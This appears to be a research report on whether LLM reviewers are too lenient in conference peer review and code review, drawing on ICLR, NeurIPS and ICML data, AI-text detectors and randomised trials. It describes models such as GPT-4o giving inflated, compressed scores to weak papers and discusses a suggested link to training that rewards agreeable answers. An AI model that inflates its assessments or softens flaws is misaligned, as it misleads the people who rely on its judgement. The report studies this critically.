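# Are AI Reviewers Too Lenient? Evidence from Scientific Peer Review and Code Review

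## How papers and code are reviewed, and what leniency means

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help to write peer reviews, the expert reports that journals and conferences use to decide which papers to publish. They also comment on proposed changes to software, and sometimes approve them. People often complain that LLMs are too lenient, either passing weak work or criticising it too gently. Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what "lenient" means, because the word covers several faults that need different remedies.

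### From submission to decision

Most of the evidence on papers comes from machine learning, where the leading venues are conferences that review full papers and are often as prestigious as journals. Three conferences recur in the research: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICML 2026 is a fair example. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) count 24,661 submissions, several times as many as three years before, and 17,886 reviewers. Above the reviewers were 1,728 area chairs, senior researchers who each handle a batch of papers. The conference accepted 26.6% of submissions.

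Each paper needs at least three reviews. ICML reviewers summarize the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and give separate marks from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Soundness has its own mark because whether a paper is correct is separate from how exciting or significant it is. Reviewers then give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The scale has no neutral middle, and ICML asks reviewers to use 3 (weak reject) and 4 (weak accept) sparingly.

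The authors then answer the reviews in a rebuttal, the reviewers reply, and the authors can respond once more. Reviewers can revise their scores and must write a final justification that takes the rebuttal into account. After a private discussion with the reviewers, the area chair writes a metareview that sums up the case and recommends acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs decide which papers are accepted.

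ICML instructs area chairs to base their recommendations on the content of the reviews, not just on average scores. Scores still matter a lot, at least at ICLR. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to 28,476 ICLR papers, using the year and the mean and spread of each paper's scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the model rated the accepted one higher about 93% of the time. A reviewer who tends to give high scores can therefore affect the outcome even if the text of the review is severe.

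### From pull request to merge

Software developers also review each other's work, but in smaller pieces and far more often. A developer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines that would change in each file (Meta calls it a diff). Colleagues read it, comment on particular lines and suggest edits. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer marks the review as "approve", "request changes" or "comment", which gives feedback without doing either. Many projects require at least one approval before anyone can merge the change into the program.

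The effect of an approval depends on the project's settings. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests, but a project's owners and administrators can merge a change that nobody has approved. A request for changes blocks the merge only if the project has a rule requiring this. Projects can also choose to have an approval lapse when the author adds code after it.

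Papers submitted to a selective conference in effect compete with each other, whereas a pull request is judged on its own and may need only one colleague's approval. The standard for approval also differs. Google's guide for code reviewers, which the software developer Willison (2019) quotes, advises approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health" of the system, even if it has faults. By that standard, a reviewer who approves imperfect code may be doing what the team wants.

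### What people hand over to an LLM

An LLM can enter either process at several points, and the amount of judgment that people delegate to it varies a great deal.

The mildest use of an LLM in reviewing is to polish the wording. The more permissive of ICML's two LLM policies in 2026 let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and improve the wording of a finished review, but not to ask for strengths and weaknesses, an outline or questions to the authors. It suggested that reviewers write down their own judgment outside the LLM and return to the LLM only for help with the language. Polishing was the use that reviewers most often reported to Kim and colleagues, although more than a third of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. An "AI-assisted review", meaning one that a person submits after using an LLM for part of the reading, judging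 or writing, may therefore contain anything from corrected grammar to an opinion taken from the LLM. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* addresses this by requiring anyone who uses an LLM to submit their own unaided assessment alongside the final text.

An LLM can also advise reviewers while they are still deciding. NeurIPS designed an experiment on this for 2026. For each paper, a volunteer reviewer is randomly assigned to work alone, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and a structured way of using it. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how each was written.

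An LLM can also write an entire review. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) officially added one such review to the two human ones in its first round. It included no rating or recommendation, so it could influence readers through its criticisms but could not inflate a score. Some reviewers also submit AI-written reviews, including the scores, as their own. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. The detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

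In code review, the important distinction is between commenting and approving. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, leaves a "comment" review by default, which does not count towards the approvals a project requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a public preview, released in September, that lets administrators count Copilot's approval like a colleague's. The option is off by default, and a project can limit it to certain files. When an AI reviewer only comments, a person still has to approve the code and may catch a bug the AI overlooked, but no person has to check the code if the AI's approval is the only one required.

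### Four things called leniency

*Score inflation* means that an LLM gives the same work higher scores, on average, than human reviewers do. This does not by itself show that the LLM is too lenient, since the humans may be too harsh. If every score at a conference rose by one point, the ranking of papers would stay the same. Inflation does harm when only some reviewers rely on an LLM, because the papers assigned to them gain an advantage.

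*Rating compression* means using only a narrow part of the rating scale. Suppose human reviewers give a weak paper 2 and a strong one 8, and an LLM gives them 5 and 6. The LLM scores the weak paper higher than the humans did and the strong one lower, so a study that looked only at weak papers would report leniency. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found severe compression in reviews generated entirely by an LLM.

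A *false acceptance* is a verdict that approves defective work. The opposite error is false rejection, and a reviewer can nearly always reduce one by committing more of the other. Inflated scores need not lead to false acceptances if the area chair discounts them. Code review often involves no scores, so the verdict is what matters there.

The fourth is *softened wording*, where a review describes a flaw so gently that readers underestimate it. Some gentleness is official policy, and NeurIPS and ICML both remind reviewers that the author may be a first-year student making a first submission. Tact becomes a fault when it hides how serious a problem is. Area chairs who follow their instructions and rely on the review's text are the most likely to be misled. An LLM asked only to polish a review could introduce this fault without changing the score.

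In the strict sense, leniency is a tendency to accept, or score highly, work that a sound standard would reject or score lower.

### Threshold and discrimination

A reviewer may accept too much because they notice flaws but have a low threshold for acceptance, or because they don't notice the flaws. The second problem is poor discrimination, meaning the reviewer is less able to give good and weak work different scores or verdicts. Signal detection theory measures threshold and discrimination separately.

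In this theory, each paper gives the reviewer an impression of its quality, which can be pictured as a point on a line. Impressions of weak papers follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around one average, and impressions of sound papers follow an equally wide one around a higher average. The reviewer accepts every paper whose impression falls above a threshold. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the averages, so a negative c means a lenient reviewer and a positive c a strict one.

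Nobody can observe an impression, but both numbers follow from the reviewer's record. Let H be the share of sound papers that the reviewer accepts, F the share of weak papers, and z the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a share into a position on the curve (z of 0.5 is 0, and z of 0.84 is about 1). The model implies z(H) = d'/2 - c and z(F) = -d'/2 - c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives discrimination, and adding them gives the threshold:

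d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -(z(H) + z(F))/2

In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, 25 are sound and 75 are weak. Reviewer A accepts 24 of the sound papers and 30 of the weak ones. Reviewer B accepts 20 of the sound papers and 60 of the weak ones. The table also shows what happens when each reviewer becomes stricter and accepts only 33 papers.

| Reviewer | Sound papers accepted (of 25) | Weak papers accepted (of 75) | H | F | d' | c |
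|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 30 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 2.0 | -0.75 |
| A, stricter | about 21 | about 12 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | -0.84 |
| B, stricter | about 8 | about 25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 |

A and B are about equally lenient by the measure c, and both accept many weak papers. A stricter threshold would fix this for A, rejecting 18 more weak papers and three more sound ones. B accepts sound and weak papers at the same rate, so at any threshold a quarter of the papers it accepts are sound, the same share as among all the papers it reviews. Telling B to be more critical would make it accept fewer papers without raising that share.

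Where reviewers give scores, researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good paper outscores a randomly chosen weak one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding a point to every score doesn't change the AUC, so a study can report inflation separately. Baumann and colleagues measured both for AI reviews and found that scores were above the human average and more weakly linked to final decisions.

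The formulas fail for a reviewer who accepts everything, because z(1) is infinite. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 test papers. The usually suspected cause is training on human approval. Developers tune LLMs on people's choices between competing answers, and a learned bias toward agreeable answers may carry over into reviewing. Verma points to this training and to the tolerant, benevolent values that the models displayed, but the article is an opinion piece and did not test the link. If the explanation is right, it explains a low threshold better than it explains poor discrimination.

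### Why there is no certain truth to score against

The example assumed that someone knows which 25 papers are sound. Nobody at a real conference knows this, and the best demonstration is an experiment that NeurIPS ran on its own review process in 2021. The programme chairs picked 10% of submissions at random, duplicated them and sent each copy to a separate committee with its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The authors knew about the duplication and answered both sets of reviews, but the committees did not know about it.

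In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues analysed 882 papers that were each reviewed by two committees and were still under consideration when the reviews were released. The committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of them (23.0%). Had both accepted papers at random at the same rate, 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Agreement was lowest on which papers to pick for special presentation. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, with three in common.

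Not all of this disagreement is error. The chairs later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, they called the paper borderline and said it could have been accepted or rejected. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they conceded that the other committee was right. But in some cases one committee had found a wrong proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

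For 50 papers in the experiment, the authors replied only to the more favourable set of reviews. Just two of those papers were accepted, so this can hardly have caused many of the disagreements. A 2014 experiment with 166 papers gave a similar disagreement rate of 25.9%. Huang notes that these two experiments are the only direct measurements, and uses public scores to estimate a rate of 20 to 25% for ICLR between 2017 and 2025. That estimate is probably a little low. With four reviewers per paper, the usual number at NeurIPS 2021, the method gave 21.9%, while the rate measured in the 2021 experiment was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

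Treating one NeurIPS committee's decisions as the truth and the other committee as the reviewer gives an H of 0.494 and an F of 0.149, which makes d' about 1.0 and c about 0.5. (Without the 118 papers that authors withdrew, d' is closer to 0.9.) A whole committee of experts, measured against another committee's decisions, therefore has half of Reviewer A's discrimination. An LLM that reached a d' of 1.0 against conference decisions would match a second human committee, and noise in those decisions might explain part of a lower score.

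It can also be hard to tell whether a reviewer was right to approve code. A merged change may hide a bug for months, and the approval looks correct until someone runs into it. Administrators can merge without approval, so a merge doesn't prove that a reviewer was satisfied. A rejected change may be sound but unwanted. Researchers can look for later repairs or start from a list of known defects, but either way they see only the bugs that somebody has found, so their count of false acceptances is probably too low.

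## What conference records show about AI-assisted reviews

Several reviewers score each conference paper, so researchers can compare an LLM-assisted review with the other reviews of the same paper without knowing how good the paper is. ICLR suits this best because it keeps the reviews of rejected papers online, while most of the public NeurIPS and ICML reviews are of accepted papers. The records don't show who used an LLM, so researchers depend on AI-text detectors. Reviewers also chose whether to use an LLM, which makes its effect hard to separate from the habits of the reviewers who use it.

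### A first estimate from ICLR 2024

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gave the first large estimate. The team ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. They counted 4,887 reviews as AI-assisted because GPTZero put the chance that a person had written them below 50%. GPTZero also flagged about 1.7% of ICLR reviews from the years before ChatGPT. After subtracting that share, the team estimated that 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. They call this a lower bound because it doesn't account for AI text that GPTZero missed. Almost half of the papers had at least one review counted as AI-assisted.

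The team compared scores on the 3,357 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and at least two human ones. For each paper, they set aside one human review as a rough reference for the paper's quality, then subtracted another human review's score from the AI-assisted review's score. They did this for every possible combination and weighted the results so that each paper counted equally. Because both reviews concern the same paper, a fashionable topic or a bad submission can't explain the difference.

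Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). Where the reference reviewer had given the lowest score, the gap was 0.45 points, with a wide interval of 0.13 to 0.78. ICLR's form offered only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and the steps between them need not be equal, so the team also fitted a model that uses only the order of the scores. In that model, when an AI-assisted and a human review of the same paper give different scores, the AI-assisted score is higher 53.4% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

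Whether the edge changes decisions depends on which papers receive it. The team matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper that had the same number of reviews, all by humans. The second paper's scores had to match the first paper's human scores, with one score left over. For example, a paper scored 5 and 6 by people and 8 by an AI-assisted reviewer could be matched with one that three people scored 5, 6 and 3. If several papers qualified, the team chose the one with the most similar abstract and reviews.

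ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than the papers they were paired with. For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6, the difference was 4.9 points, above a base acceptance rate of 73.6%.

This result is much less certain than the one about scores. The team tested seven score bands, and only the borderline group showed a statistically significant effect (p = 0.024), which is fairly weak evidence given the number of tests. The team's sensitivity analysis also found that the effect could lose its significance if some hidden factor gave one paper in a borderline pair a chance above 52%, instead of 50%, of getting the AI-assisted review. Research topic might be such a factor, since the matched papers shared a keyword in only about a fifth of pairs.

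The journal version (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) has the same title and keeps all these headline figures. It also uses open-source detectors to estimate how many reviews were AI-assisted.

### Favouritism or general leniency

Sharma and colleagues examined over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and from ICML in 2025. They tested whether AI-assisted reviews are especially lenient toward AI-assisted papers, as they might be if LLMs favor text like their own.

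Their detector works by word frequency. It comes from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), in which Liang, Izzo and colleagues estimated how much conference reviewers were using LLMs. The method needs two tables of how often each word occurs, one for human text and one for LLM text. Sharma and colleagues used tables based on abstracts of computer science papers and on LLM paraphrases of the same abstracts. From these the program works out how probable each sentence x of a review would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if an LLM had, Q(x). It then treats the review as a mixture in which a share α comes from the LLM, and picks the α that makes the whole text most probable, by maximising

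log L(α) = Σ log[(1 - α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

over all the sentences. A review with an α above 0.15 counts as AI-assisted, and so does a paper. By this measure 15.5% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted, almost the same share as GPTZero gave, and 26.7% of ICLR 2025 reviews. Only 3.3% of the 2025 papers crossed the threshold.

Sharma and colleagues first fitted a regression to the ICLR scores:

score = β0 + β1(AI paper) + β2(AI review) + β3(AI paper × AI review) + research area + error

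Human-written papers got an estimated 0.25 extra points from an AI-assisted review (β2), and AI-assisted papers got 0.63 (β2 + β3). The difference of 0.38 points (β3) was highly significant and looks like favouritism.

The regression compares different papers, and human reviewers rated the AI-assisted ones lower, at 4.15 on average against 5.12 for the rest. The team therefore took the 10,945 papers that had both kinds of review and subtracted each paper's average human score from its average AI-assisted score. For human-written papers, the AI-assisted scores were 0.24 points higher, almost the same gap as in the regression. For AI-assisted papers, the gap shrank to 0.34 points. The remaining difference of 0.10 points is about a quarter of the apparent favouritism in the regression, and it fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

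The team next sorted the papers into four quality groups, using the score from one randomly chosen human review of each paper, and compared the remaining reviews. Because the sorting score came from a separate human review, a generous AI-assisted review could not lift a weak paper into a better group. Among papers that the held-out reviewer scored 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. The gap shrank to roughly zero for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the bottom group and 2.2% of the top group, so a reviewer who is lenient toward all weak papers will seem to favour AI-assisted ones.

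A rough calculation suggests leniency toward the weakest papers is enough to explain the remaining 0.10 points. The bottom group included 52% of AI-assisted papers, compared with 27% of human-written ones. If only the papers in that group gained points, 0.45 each, the average gain would be 0.23 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.12 for human-written ones, a difference of 0.11. Both averages are about 0.1 points below the measured ones, so reviewers are probably somewhat lenient toward middling papers too.

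Within the two middle groups, AI-assisted reviews still favoured AI-assisted papers by about half a point in the regression. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to differences between papers, because the within-paper comparison found no significant favouritism in any group. But each of those two groups had fewer than 70 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest effect.

A single held-out score is also a crude measure of quality. Baumann and colleagues found that two human reviewers' scores for the same ICLR 2026 paper correlate at only 0.18. Many papers in the bottom group must have had a harsh reviewer and no serious flaw, so the leniency towards papers that are actually weak may exceed half a point.

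The final decisions also suggest that AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient. Counting any score above 5 as a vote to accept, Sharma and colleagues found that human reviews agreed with ICLR's decision 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted ones 73.8%. Where the held-out score was 5, the figures were 75.0% and 69.5%, and in nine out of ten of the AI-assisted disagreements the reviewer had favoured a paper that ICLR rejected. Where the held-out score was 8, the two kinds of review agreed with the decision equally often. These figures suggest that AI-assisted reviewers favoured more weak papers without recognising more good ones. In signal detection terms, that means a lower threshold and somewhat poorer discrimination.

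All of these findings come from about 75,000 ICLR reviews. AI-assisted and other reviews differed little in the NeurIPS and ICML data, which cover almost only accepted papers, and among ICLR's accepted papers. This would be expected if the leniency is toward weak papers, but it is weaker evidence than the held-out scores because the reviewers' scores helped decide which papers were accepted.

### What GPT-4o does without a reviewer

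In an AI-assisted review, a person submits the score and may have ignored the LLM's assessment or never asked for one. To see how an LLM reviews alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, review 540 ICLR 2025 papers, plus 375 accepted ICLR papers, 375 NeurIPS papers and 375 ICML papers. The prompt included the conference's guidelines and did not ask the model to be lenient or harsh. They avoided the newer GPT-5 because its training data probably included the real reviews.

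GPT-4o gave nearly every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality, although human reviewers could not choose a 7. The table shows how far the scores from both kinds of review exceeded human scores at ICLR.

| Reviews compared with human ones | Human-written papers | AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted, across papers | +0.25 | +0.63 |
| AI-assisted, within the same paper | +0.24 | +0.34 |
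| AI-assisted, across accepted papers only | -0.05 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4o alone, within the same paper | +1.62 | +2.25 |
| GPT-4o alone, accepted papers only | +0.71 | +0.67 |

GPT-4o's scores are both inflated and compressed. They exceed human scores even for accepted papers, and the gap is much larger when weak papers are included. Again, there is no sign of favouritism when weak papers are excluded. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones vary widely. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), two of the six models rated fewer than a fifth of papers worth accepting.

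For human-written papers, the bonus in AI-assisted reviews is only about 15% of the bonus in GPT-4o's own reviews. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people who use an LLM moderate its leniency, perhaps by lowering its scores or by using it only to expand their own criticisms. Because the 15% is an average, it doesn't show how the moderation is spread across reviewers. Most of them may raise their scores a little, or 15% may copy the LLM's score while the rest use it only to edit their prose. In the second case, a few papers would gain a point and a half and most would gain nothing.

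Area chairs use LLMs as well. The same detector marked 49% of ICLR's 2025 metareviews as AI-assisted. Sharma and colleagues predicted each paper's acceptance from the average and spread of its scores, its research area and whether its metareview was AI-assisted. Papers with an AI-assisted metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, enough to turn an even chance into 55%. Raising a paper's average score by 0.06 points would do the same. (The published confidence interval looks much too narrow for a sample of at most 19,000 papers, but a realistic one would probably still exclude zero.)

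By contrast, GPT-4o on its own was stricter than the conference. The team gave it all the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked for a metareview of each. It accepted 44 papers (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%). The conference's rate is so high because the sample leaves out papers that authors withdrew. The conference had accepted all 44 of GPT-4o's choices, so measured against the conference's decisions, GPT-4o made no false acceptances and 63 false rejections. It is not surprising that GPT-4o chose only accepted papers, since it could read the human scores that largely determine real decisions. Its strictness is more interesting, because the same model was far too generous as a reviewer.

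Sharma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may not interpret scores the way reviewers use them in practice. ICLR's form labels an 8 "accept", but reviewers generally keep it for very good papers. A model that took the labels literally would give high scores too easily, and would also underrate the support implied by the middling scores that people give to papers they want to accept. If that is right, agreeableness is not the whole explanation for LLM leniency, and how strict a model is depends a lot on the task.

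It also means that area chairs who wrote AI-assisted metareviews were probably not just following the LLM's verdict. The LLM may not have made them more lenient. They may have used it when they had already decided to accept, since an acceptance is easy to summarise, and written the rejections themselves. Or lenient area chairs may like LLMs more.

### Pangram's analysis of ICLR 2026

In November 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University offered a bounty for an analysis of ICLR 2026 reviews because he suspected that an LLM had written some of the reviews of one submission. Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, did the analysis. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 21% of the reviews were fully AI-generated, the figure Baumann and colleagues rely on, and that more than half showed at least some AI involvement.

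Pangram's detector has five grades, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy editing to fully AI-generated, so it can distinguish uses of AI that the earlier studies grouped together. Average review scores rose with the grade of AI involvement. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports averages of about 4.1 for fully human-written reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones.

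Reviewers who use AI may be more generous to begin with, so the difference in averages doesn't prove Emi's claim that they must be letting AI judge the papers. Emi assumes that the averages would be equal if reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions. These are also plain averages over all papers, without the within-paper comparison of the earlier studies.

The gap is also oddly small, since it should be well over a point if reviewers had pasted in scores from a model like GPT-4o. Reviewers may have used stricter models or lowered the scores, or people may have chosen the scores in many of the "fully AI-generated" reviews. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* mentions earlier community analyses in which AI-generated reviews were harsher than human ones, but gives no figures.

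Baumann and colleagues used Pangram's labels to test how well the average human score and the average AI score predicted the final decision on 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. The AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores. Part of this gap exists because most papers have more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. When the team required at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed, with AUCs of 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores.

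The organisers may have widened the gap. According to ICLR's retrospective on the 2026 review process, they ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. If area chairs gave those reviews less weight, the scores would have looked less predictive than they were. Human and AI scores together predicted decisions better (0.884) than human scores alone, so the AI scores carried some information, though part of that gain may again come from averaging more scores.

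### What detector errors do to the estimates

Detector errors would normally shrink a difference in scores rather than create one, because putting some AI-assisted reviews in the human group and some human reviews in the AI group makes the two groups more alike. The results of Russo Latona and colleagues also held when they flagged a review only if GPTZero estimated a less than 5% chance of human authorship, which reduced the share of reviews flagged as AI-assisted to just over 7%.

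Detector errors that depend on the score are more worrying. Words of praise such as "commendable", "excels" and "meticulous" are among the 30 that best predicted a GPTZero flag, so a detector might mistake a person's enthusiastic review for AI writing, which would raise the AI group's average score. This can't matter much for GPTZero. If its error rate was the same as before ChatGPT, about a tenth of the flagged reviews were false alarms, and those would have to score about 1.4 points above other human reviews to produce the whole gap of 0.14. Sharma and colleagues' detector is more vulnerable because it uses only word frequencies, which it learned from abstracts rather than reviews.

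Pangram's detector rarely mistakes human text for AI text. Emi ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated. It is less reliable on reviews that a person and an LLM wrote together. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs polish them, rewrite them from their key points, or write new reviews of the same papers. Pangram labelled none of the originals as AI and about 3% of the polished ones. But in a test with newer models and varied prompts, it labelled as AI 93% of the reviews that an LLM had expanded from a person's key points to about four times the length of those points.

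In those expanded reviews, a human made the assessment but an LLM wrote most of the words. Saha and colleagues therefore think the 21% figure probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which presents a rival detector, shows how much the count can depend on the detector used. For the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, Pangram's detector classed 24% as fully AI-generated and 32% as human reviews refined by an LLM, while the rival detector put 5% and 61% in those categories. Nobody knows the true labels, so it is unclear which detector, if either, is right.

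Baumann and colleagues defend the Pangram labels by checking them against 58 reviews that authors had publicly complained were AI-generated. Pangram had labeled 50 of them fully AI-generated and only two fully human. This is some evidence that the labels are reliable for blatant cases, but Pangram had put them online, and some authors may have looked them up before complaining. The check also leaves out reviews that nobody complained about, and the mixed ones are likely to be among those.

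If the top grade is overcounted and many of the reviews in it carry scores chosen by humans, the 0.3-point gap understates how lenient a review becomes when the reviewer leaves all of it to AI, including the score.

### Scores after the rebuttal

Reviewers can change their scores after the authors reply, and OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, overwrites the old scores. Sharma and colleagues could therefore see only final scores, which other reviewers and the authors may have influenced. They point to earlier research in which 75 to 81% of review scores stayed the same and reviewers who changed their scores tended to move towards their colleagues' scores. Such movement would narrow any gap between AI-assisted and human reviews.

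ICLR 2026 offers a partial check on whether score revisions during discussion explain the gap. Fully AI-generated reviews already had the higher average score in Emi's analysis, which came out when much of the discussion was still to come, so later revisions are unlikely to be the main cause. Shortly afterwards, midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of many authors and reviewers, and the organisers reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values.

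### Who turns to an LLM

A more serious concern is that comparing two reviews of the same paper does not control for differences between the reviewers. Sharma and colleagues describe the difference between the scores as the actual effect of LLM assistance, but that is true only if the two reviewers would have given the same score, on average, without an LLM.

Reviewers who used an LLM might have given similar scores without one. Plagiarism Today, citing a report in *Nature*, notes that ICLR 2026 reviewers had two weeks to review five papers each. A reviewer who leaves this to the last evening may well use an LLM. The same reviewer may also skim the paper, miss its faults and give it a safe 6, and would have done so without the LLM.

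There is good evidence that hurried and less engaged reviewers use LLMs more. For ICLR 2024, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* estimates the share of LLM text at 11.3% in reviews filed within three days of the deadline and 8.8% in earlier ones. The share was 12.8% in reviews that cited no other work and 6.5% in reviews that cited some. It was 13.3% for reviewers who never replied in the discussion and 3.6% for those who replied at least four times.

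The other half of the explanation, that such reviewers are more lenient, has no comparable support. Tired reviewers might just as well reject papers on a first impression. But they would only need to be slightly more lenient to explain the gap, which is about a seventh of the standard deviation of human reviewers' scores for human-written papers at ICLR (1.74 points).

Both explanations fit the main patterns in the data. A reviewer who skims will miss faults mostly in papers that have many, so leniency would be concentrated on weak papers with or without an LLM. Scores would also rise with Pangram's grades if the busiest reviewers delegate the most to LLMs. GPT-4o's solo reviews support a real LLM effect, because they show the same pattern more strongly and no hurried person was involved. But they can't show how much of the gap in real reviews comes from the LLM.

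Conference organisers already have records of who wrote each review, so they could compare the same person's scores before and after that person began to use an LLM. Outsiders could check whether ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT that came in late and cited nothing were already more lenient towards weak papers. Random assignment, which Kim and colleagues used at ICML 2026, avoids confounding LLM use with haste. If haste is the cause, banning LLMs would not reduce the leniency.

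## Randomised trials at ICLR and ICML

Random assignment can separate the effect of an LLM from the habits of the reviewers who choose to use one, and two conferences have tried it. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues compared a ban on LLMs with a policy that allowed some LLM help. At ICLR 2025, another team sent AI feedback to about half of the reviewers after they had written their reviews. Neither conference let an LLM judge the papers, so the trials give indirect evidence about whether AI reviewers are too lenient.

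### The two policies at ICML 2026

ICML's "conservative" policy banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and grammar checkers. Its "permissive" policy let reviewers use LLMs to polish text and understand papers, but not to judge them, and reviewers could upload the paper to an LLM with suitable privacy terms. Under both policies, reviewers had to read the whole body of the paper and were responsible for everything in the review.

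Authors and reviewers first stated their preferences. For 7,041 main-track papers, authors insisted on the ban, which required them to be willing to follow it as reviewers too. For the other 16,877 papers, authors accepted either policy. Of the reviewers ICML asked, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and half were happy with either. The trial included only people who had left the choice open, and it randomised papers and reviewers separately.

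Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, ICML switched a random tenth (1,686) to the ban. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy. Only reviewers under the ban could review the switched papers, but reviewers under either policy could review the unswitched papers. The published totals imply that roughly six in ten reviews of the unswitched papers came from reviewers under the permissive policy.

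ICML selected reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. It randomly placed 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' scores on the 940 papers with at least one review from each group, so differences between papers can't affect the result. They warn that these reviewers may differ from other reviewers in field and seniority.

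Switching a paper to the ban changes which reviewers it can get as well as the rules they follow, because reviewers who asked for the permissive policy can't be assigned to papers under the ban. Randomising reviewers between the policies changes only the rules.

### Scores and acceptance

| Outcome | Papers switched to the ban (1,686) | Papers left under the permissive policy (15,191) | Permissive minus ban, same paper (940 papers), with 95% interval |
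|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not compared |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (-0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (-0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chair's rating of the review (-2.5 to 2.5) | -0.05 | 0.03 | -0.007 (-0.112 to 0.097), 560 papers |

Scores were almost identical in both comparisons, and ICML accepted a slightly higher share of papers under the ban, a difference that chance easily explains. If the permissive policy had made reviewers more lenient, papers reviewed under it should have had higher scores and a higher acceptance rate.

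There is no clear sign of rating compression either. The standard deviation of the papers' average scores was 0.72 under the permissive policy and 0.74 under the ban, and a test comparing the full distributions found no significant difference (p = 0.34). If reviewers under the permissive policy had scored the weakest papers leniently, that group should have had fewer very low averages.

Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. Area chairs also rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale that corrects for how generous each area chair is. Area chairs may have been partly rewarding length, since the difference fell to 0.04 once Kim and colleagues adjusted for it. They point to an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. The difference in ratings disappeared in a comparison between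 randomised reviewers of the same paper, although the uncertainty interval for that comparison includes 0.08.

These ratings measure how good a review looks to an area chair. Nobody checked whether the longer reviews found more real flaws, so the trial can't show whether the permissive policy made reviewers better or worse at telling good papers from weak ones.

### How far reviewers followed the rules

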